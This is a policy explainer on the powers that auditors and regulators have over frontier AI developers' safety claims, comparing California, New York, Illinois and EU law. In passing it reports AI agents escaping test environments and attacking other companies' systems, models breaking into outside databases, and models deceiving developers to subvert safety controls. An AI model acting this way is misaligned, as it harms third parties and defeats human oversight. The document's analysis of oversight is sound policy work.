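# Ex ante and ex post powers in the auditing of AI developers' safety claims

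## What an audit of a safety claim is, and what can follow it

Policy writers call the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models frontier developers, and laws identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. These companies publish safety claims, which are statements about how dangerous their models are, how well their safeguards work and how they manage the risks. An audit of a safety claim is a check by an outside party who can see information that the public cannot. The practice is new. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed only in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

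People who favour auditing disagree about what should happen when a check fails. Some would have the developer publish a corrected statement and face penalties or lawsuits if the original misled anyone. Lawyers call such powers ex post because they apply after a claim is published or harm has happened. Others want a regulator to have ex ante powers, which would let it block, redirect or set conditions on a developer's actions before harm occurs. A middle group would begin with requests and binding orders and stop a model only if those fail. Miranda Bogen, founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

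### Where developers make their claims

Most safety claims appear in three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, which sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks, and when it will hold a model back. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Since then 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The claims in a framework are largely promises that the company will take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability.

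A model report, which many developers call a system card, accompanies the release of a particular model and gives its test results. These reports vary considerably in quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that developers often left out details of their methods and sometimes did not name their outside testers.

In a risk report, the developer argues step by step, as in a legal brief, that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now version 3.4) provides for such reports and sets rules for redactions and for choosing outside reviewers. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misalignment (models acting on aims that their makers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert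 capabilities, another is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the seventh is that the company has thought through enough of the ways things could go wrong.

Claims like these are hard to audit because "unlikely" and "low" are judgements about evidence. An accountant can count the cash and say whether the balance is right, but the auditor of a safety claim mostly has to ask whether the evidence justifies that degree of confidence. A claim can fail this check even if no one has shown it to be false.

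### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed definition of frontier AI auditing. They define it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep and secure access to non-public information, so testing a public chatbot from outside is not auditing in this sense, though the tester may learn a lot.

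Verification checks whether a specific claim, commitment or figure is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used to train a model. Evaluation against a standard assesses whether what the company does is good enough. A developer can pass one and fail the other. It may truthfully say that it tested a model for two days even though the testing was poor, or it may do good work and overstate it. The natural remedy for a false claim is a corrected disclosure, meaning a revised public or regulatory statement that replaces the wrong one, and for poor practice it is to improve the practice.

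The second half is weak in AI because there is little to measure companies against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing rules contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some safety and security policy. So an auditor often holds a developer to a framework that the developer wrote and can rewrite. Legal definitions of an audit can also be narrower than Brundage and colleagues'. California's new laws on AI auditors define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

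How much a reader can conclude from an audit depends on how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends perhaps a few weeks on one system and takes most of what the company says at face value. Their sample conclusion for this level reads, in part, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Such an audit would miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and anything the company concealed. At the second level, the auditor works for months, interviews staff and reruns some of the company's own tests. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. They regarded the top two levels, which aim to catch deliberate deception, as out of reach in January 2026.

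This is a proposal, and some of its many authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Its authors write that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they count a METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

### The ladder of powers

An auditor or regulator may hold any of six powers. From weakest to strongest, they are the powers to see, publish, request a corrected disclosure, order a correction, restrict or stop a model, and approve in advance.

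The power to see a developer's internal material comes first because the other powers depend on it, but an auditor may have that power alone. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, so the public could read it only because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed.

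The right to publish can be partial. Two weeks later METR issued a second review on terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information but let METR disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers, so readers got METR's conclusions with only part of the evidence for them.

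The next power is to request a corrected disclosure. The developer may refuse, and the auditor has little leverage except publicity. An auditor who cannot publish has even less. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) described a similar position, in which auditors could make recommendations and the laboratories decided whether to act on them. Apollo, itself an auditor, concluded that regulators acting on auditors' advice should eventually be able to enforce safety standards.

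An order to correct removes the developer's choice about whether to act. The regulator may demand a new statement or issue a corrective order. A corrective order is a binding instruction to change conduct, but it falls short of a general ban or a licence requirement. For example, the regulator might tell a company to repeat a test properly or to add a filter by a certain date.

A further power is to restrict or stop a model, so that some or all users lose access to it. In November 2026 a panel of experts advised California to let state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system when its developer refuses to contain it (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The panel also wanted the state to license auditors as independent verification organizations and to revoke the licences of those that lose their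 independence. The federal government had already used export restrictions against an Anthropic model. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, it lifted them without saying what had changed to make the model safe.

The strongest power is prior approval, under which an activity may not start until a regulator or accredited body approves it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how a country might introduce this in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually need permission, as is required for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments.

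An evaluator can have the power to test an AI model before release without its approval being required for the release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework built around mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The Center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

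Private auditors can seldom do more than make requests. The powers to issue orders, impose shutdowns and grant approvals belong to governments, so an auditor's finding must reach a government before it can bind anyone, and either body can fail on its own. The auditor may stay silent to keep a client. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. A regulator may hear of a problem and do nothing.

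### When a power acts, and what it reaches

The ladder ranks powers by force, and "ex ante" and "ex post" sort them by time, but neither is quite enough. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI and finds these categories malleable. For instance, a duty to disclose works much like a licence if nobody may sell the product until an official has accepted the disclosure. It helps to ask whether a power acts before or after the event, and whether it applies to what the company says or what it does. Ordinary commerce has examples of all four combinations.

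| | Reaches the statement | Reaches the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before the event | Officials review a share prospectus before the company sells the shares | A medicines regulator approves a drug before anyone may sell it |
| Acts after the event | A company corrects annual accounts that it has already published | A manufacturer recalls a product that customers have already bought |

Officials review a prospectus before the shares are sold, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) describes the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as letting companies take enormous financial risks as long as they do not mislead investors about them. The same limit applies when the SEC acts afterwards. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000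 after the SEC found that they had misdescribed their use of AI. The SEC penalised them for the description rather than for the use itself.

Drug approval determines whether a drug can be sold. In the United States it became compulsory only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues cite this history as typical of how industries come under strict oversight. A recall also governs conduct, but it applies to goods already in people's homes and depends on finding them.

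Much current AI policy falls in the left-hand column. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes California's frontier AI law as one under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the means to verify the claims.

Whether a power is ex ante or ex post also depends on the event it is measured against. A developer trains an AI model, uses it inside the company (internal deployment) and releases it, and someone may later do serious harm with it. An order to withdraw a released model is ex post to the release and ex ante to any harm that has not yet happened. Someone who opposes ex ante regulation because it would delay launches could therefore support a withdrawal power without contradiction. Approval before release comes too late to prevent harm that arises during internal deployment. Withdrawal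 works only while the developer controls the copies, so it is ineffective once the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are free to download or have been stolen.

### An invalid test

Suppose a developer releases a model and says in the model report that its safeguards stop the model from giving anyone real help with cyberattacks. The only evidence is a test in which staff sent the model several hundred plainly worded requests for attack software, and the safeguards blocked nearly all of them. An auditor reads the test records and finds that nobody tried to get round the safeguards. Real attackers would disguise a request or split it into steps that look harmless. Brundage and colleagues ask that evaluations measure what they claim to measure and that testers put safeguards under strong adversarial pressure. This test met neither standard, so it is invalid as support for the claim.

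The auditor has not shown that the claim is false. The safeguards might hold against determined attackers, they might fail and expose a model too weak at hacking to matter, or they might fail and expose a capable one. Correcting the report is right in all three cases, because the developer claimed more than it knew. Withdrawing the model is right only in the third, and finding out which case applies would take a proper test and some weeks. Someone has to decide what happens to the model in the meantime, and who bears the consequences of a wrong guess.

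The response to the flaw would differ with each power on the ladder. An auditor who can only see the records may warn the company's board but can do nothing more. Publishing the finding would alert customers but also attackers, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary. If asked, the developer might revise its claim to say that it has not established how well the safeguards work. A regulator that can issue corrective orders could require a new test by a fixed date and tighter filters until then. One that can restrict the model could limit it to vetted customers or take it down. If release had required prior approval, the developer would have had to submit the test beforehand, and the flaw would have mattered then if the regulator's staff had noticed it.

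What can follow an audit also depends on when the auditor finds the flaw. If the model is still in internal deployment, there may be no published claim to correct and no product to withdraw, and only a power over conduct inside the company would make a difference.

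## What AI auditors and regulators can do under present law

No American state yet lets its officials restrict or stop a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety claims and fining them for certain failures, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models and require it to withdraw a model from the market.

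There is no equivalent federal statute. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, the federal government has used export controls against particular models, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put testing requirements into federal law.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a transparency report that includes the results of their safety assessments. Every three months, they must also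 send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The quarterly summaries cover models that the public may never have seen, so they give the state some view of internal deployment. That view is limited because the developer writes the summaries and no outside auditor has to check them.

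These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A false claim about a lesser danger falls outside these special rules, though ordinary consumer law may still cover it.

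California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks, and they can be liable for failing to follow them. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

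That exception would matter a good deal in the case of the invalid safeguard test, where staff sent a model several hundred plainly worded requests and reported, perhaps sincerely, that its safeguards worked. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that no reasonable developer would have relied on such a test, and there are few agreed testing standards to cite. The case would be easier if the developer's framework had promised adversarial testing and the records showed none, because the developer would then have broken its own published rule. A vaguely worded framework therefore leaves the state less to enforce.

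The maximum penalty under the act is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act gives no official the power to order a new test or take a model off sale, so a developer could pay the fine and go on selling the model.

SB 53 does not require an audit either. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. A developer could probably meet this duty by promising only modest use of third parties.

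Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law generally covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. National Law Review also lists incidents in which a model deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. Campaigners for tighter rules want a lower threshold that would cover this year's incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

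The limits of SB 53 were deliberate. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, and would have clarified liability for harm. CalMatters describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a way to gather evidence, because legislating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting too long could leave people exposed. They also say California will need stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

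California can still ask a court to change a developer's conduct under older, general laws. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over one of the summer's hacking incidents, alleging a public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The judge could in effect issue a corrective order, but only after the state had proved its case or persuaded the court to act while the case was pending.

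### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have made the first judgement about the risk, and no official would have had to approve a release, but the law would have governed what they did as well as what they published.

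Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments seem to have removed the ban. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the amended act with the California and Illinois laws and lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and registration, but no restriction on release. Cooley, another law firm, likewise describes the amended act as requiring developers to assess and disclose their risks.

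The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must renew their registration every two years. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act does not require audits.

Sources give two sets of thresholds for New York's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists them as more than $100 million in computing costs for a covered model and at least 100 people for a catastrophe. Latham & Watkins treat New York's thresholds as materially identical to those in California and Illinois. The $100 million and 100-person figures match the 2025 bill, so they are probably out of date.

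### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois is the first American state to require an audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The act requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the auditor will in practice check the company largely against rules it wrote itself. A developer may change those rules if it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains why.

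According to Latham & Watkins, the audit report must describe any material deviations from the act, explain each one and recommend improvements. It must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The remaining requirements concern the audit itself, such as its methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The firm's list does not include an opinion on whether a model is safe, so an auditor could properly report that a developer had complied with the act even if its models had become more dangerous that year.

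The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises or forbidding notes and copies. These rules are meant to prevent leaks that could help a rival or an attacker, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

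Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Latham & Watkins say this copy is redacted too, which would give officials much the same text as the public. The developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

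Neither Latham & Watkins nor Levi and colleagues mentions a duty for developers to carry out the auditor's recommendations or for officials to respond to them. The developer must publish a bad report but may not have to do anything more. A bad report still puts indirect pressure on the developer, because a material deviation from the act may itself be a violation, and the report will already contain much of the case. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A developer that takes this advice may press for cautious wording, which would make the reports less useful to everyone else.

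The act limits the more obvious conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire the same one the next year. Latham & Watkins point out that qualified firms will be scarce at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers often have no experience with formal audits.

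The state may also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if it judges them substantially equivalent. A weak federal standard would not meet this test as written, but the agency would face some political pressure when applying it, since the Trump administration opposes state laws on AI developers.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who carries out a covered audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company. Mondaq reports that each audit report must cover the audit's limits, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and measures to remedy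 any deficiencies. An auditor can lose its registration for a confirmed violation.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration for auditors that the agency designates as independent verification organizations (IVOs) after judging their expertise. The agency must draw up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

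Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this expressly. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding. It need not report what it found at any developer, so the state may learn nothing from IVOs about the companies they audit.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour, but concedes that the clause's meaning is unclear. The clause could also hurt a company, because a plaintiff who found an ignored warning in the audit report would have strong evidence.

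Under these laws, a developer still picks and pays whoever checks it, so the pressure that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators remains. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

### What California's experts recommended

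Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It moved the agency's deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and told the agency to have the auditor registry running by December 1, 2027. It also called for advice, developed with national experts, on four possible changes to the law:

- requiring large developers to have IVOs on site for periodic audits
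- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI. Its recommendations on embedding auditors concern continuous work and access more than a permanent on-site presence. Licensed IVOs would turn state standards into tests, assess developers on an ongoing basis with sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns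 of dangerous AI models*, an Anadolu Agency story carried by UA.News. Giving regulators unredacted findings would close the gap in the Illinois law.

A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that the state, not the companies, should set a baseline for all developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. An auditor could then measure a developer against a standard other than the developer's own framework. CalMatters reports that the experts also asked the state to consider whether it should assign evaluations to auditors itself, and proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

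Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, to issue the proposed shutdown order. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The invalid safeguard test would not justify a shutdown by this standard, because it shows that the developer does not know whether the safeguards work, which is not compelling evidence that catastrophe is imminent.

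The experts' advice on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, would give the state power at an earlier stage, when it could cap the development and use of such methods. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains the cap as a limit on how much computing power a company may devote to having AIs do AI research (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Officials would then redirect work inside the company, possibly before there was a new model to test or a public claim to correct.

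None of this is law. Wiblin writes that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Supporters of auditing disagree about how much legal compulsion would achieve. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations that carry out assessments only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

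### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators much more power. It places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial methods, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

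The Commission acts through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can request a developer's documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. If that proves insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts would work for the regulator, unlike auditors in Illinois, who work for the developer.

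Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer take measures to comply with the act, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer before a request is made, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

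The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. A company can face the same fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing access for an evaluation. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review a fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

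Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. Under its safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it puts a systemic-risk model on the market, a report on that model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a suitable one. The AI Office can see the developer's case early and act on it, but the developer does not need its approval to release the model.

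If the developer in the safeguard example sold its model in Europe, the AI Office could ask for the test records and then bring in experts to attack the safeguards properly. If the safeguards failed and exposed a dangerous capability, the Commission could request stronger filters or a withdrawal. The investigation would produce the evidence that the original test did not, although the model would probably stay on sale in the meantime. The act would help less with a model that the developer used only for its own research, because its duties apply mainly to models on the European market.

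Laws that require advance approval mainly cover particular uses of AI rather than frontier models as such. In the European Union, certain high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the AI Act's requirements. The company can often carry out this assessment itself. Cooley reports that high-risk systems in Vietnam must undergo assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

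The table sets out the enacted laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Who checks | Against what standard | Who sees the result | What officials can order | Maximum penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | The act and the developer's own framework | The public reads frameworks and transparency reports; the state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Nothing under the act itself | $1 million per violation |
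| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | The act and the developer's own framework | The public reads frameworks and transparency reports; the state receives incident reports | No power to order changes or stop a release among the listed provisions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor that the developer hires each year | The act, including the developer's own framework | The public and the state receive a redacted report | No power to order changes or stop a release among the listed provisions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
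| California SB 813 and AB 1405, in stages to 2029 | Registered auditors and IVOs, if a developer chooses to hire one | State law and the auditor's own methods | Mainly the client | Removal of an auditor from the registry or loss of IVO status | None for going without an audit |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | The act, with the code of practice as one way to comply | The AI Office | Documents, access to models, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

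## The case for relying on disclosure, correction and penalties afterwards

Officials in California, New York and Illinois can punish a developer for a false safety claim, but their new frontier AI laws give them no power to stop its model. Many supporters of those laws think that is right for now. They want developers to disclose what they do, correct what proves wrong, and pay if they mislead people or cause harm.

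### Trust but verify

The slogan for this approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of academics and industry experts wrote after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues developed the argument for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They call the choice between legislating too early and legislating too late an "evidence dilemma".

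They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. The law leaves precautions to the developers because they have much of the technical expertise, and what they disclose can help lawmakers write better rules later.

Past alarms lend this argument some weight. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 commentators feared amateurs would use synthetic DNA to build dangerous germs. A later study found that most of the amateurs were still learning the basics. If Congress had legislated at the height of the panic, it would have restricted people who posed little threat. Guha and colleagues compare this panic to early claims that chatbots could help novices start a pandemic, and note that Wikipedia offered much the same guidance.

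That parallel is weaker now. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that risks that were once hypothetical are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Lawmakers therefore have some of the evidence they were waiting for. Most of the rest comes from the companies, which decide what to test and how to describe the results. Gathering evidence also has no natural end, so a developer that prefers light rules can always ask for more.

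The Carnegie group replies that SB 53 should not be the last law, and it also wants California to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year after California passed SB 53, which is some sign that the approach can lead to stronger rules. Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI, and Michael Chen at the California office that receives developers' risk summaries.

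### The dispute over SB 1047

The same disagreement arose in 2024 over a bill, SB 1047. The July version would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols, much like today's safety frameworks, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance for companies to consider, and the state could have sued for large penalties before anyone was harmed.

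In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) called this "pre-harm enforcement" and asked lawmakers to drop most of it. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so the state could easily require the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying the policy to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Detailed rules written at that stage might lock the whole industry into poor methods.

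Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not control its contents. If weaknesses in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. The state would keep a narrow power to act before any harm, but only if a protocol was missing or not implemented, the developer had made a materially false statement about it, or there was an imminent catastrophic risk to the public.

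The legislature adopted many of the changes in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" in the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but it remained uneasy about the rules for auditors and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill.

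Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained the worry about premature rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He wrote that a company with a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, then find that the list left out some of the biggest risks. He said this had happened several times with Anthropic's voluntary policies. The 95 percent figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, but the experience is relevant because Anthropic could rewrite its own policies far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

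If a company can easily rewrite its safety policy, it can also easily weaken it. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it itself warned that, without compulsory disclosure, competition could tempt developers to scale back their safety programmes. Disclosure makes such cuts visible, and rivals and customers may then object, but it does not prevent them.

The concern about locking in bad practice also applies more to some powers than others. A statute that lists approved tests could preserve a poor one for years, but ordering one company to repeat a flawed test carries much less of that risk.

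Another problem with prior approval is delay. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called a proposed federal testing body "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also predicted that the largest companies would come to control it. Guha and colleagues share the concern that heavy rules may protect powerful incumbents. Amodei wants an AI regulator modelled on the one for aviation, yet he complains in the same essay that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation. A queue for frontier models would at least be short, since only a handful of companies train them. That might make the incumbency problem worse, because those few companies would know the regulator well.

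### Who chooses the precautions, and who pays

Deterrence leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows most about its own model, and holds it responsible for a bad choice. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that developers should have to look for catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps against them, because they can train a model to refuse. It contrasted them with a laptop manufacturer, which courts would not blame for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. A developer's published protocol would record what the company had thought reasonable, and after a disaster a court could compare the protocol with what the rest of the industry was doing.

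This gives a developer reason to keep improving its precautions instead of merely complying with a fixed rule. Anthropic added that people who doubt catastrophic risk could skip the precautions "at their own peril". But the people the model harmed would bear most of that risk, though they had no say in the choice, and after a large enough disaster the company they sued could not pay.

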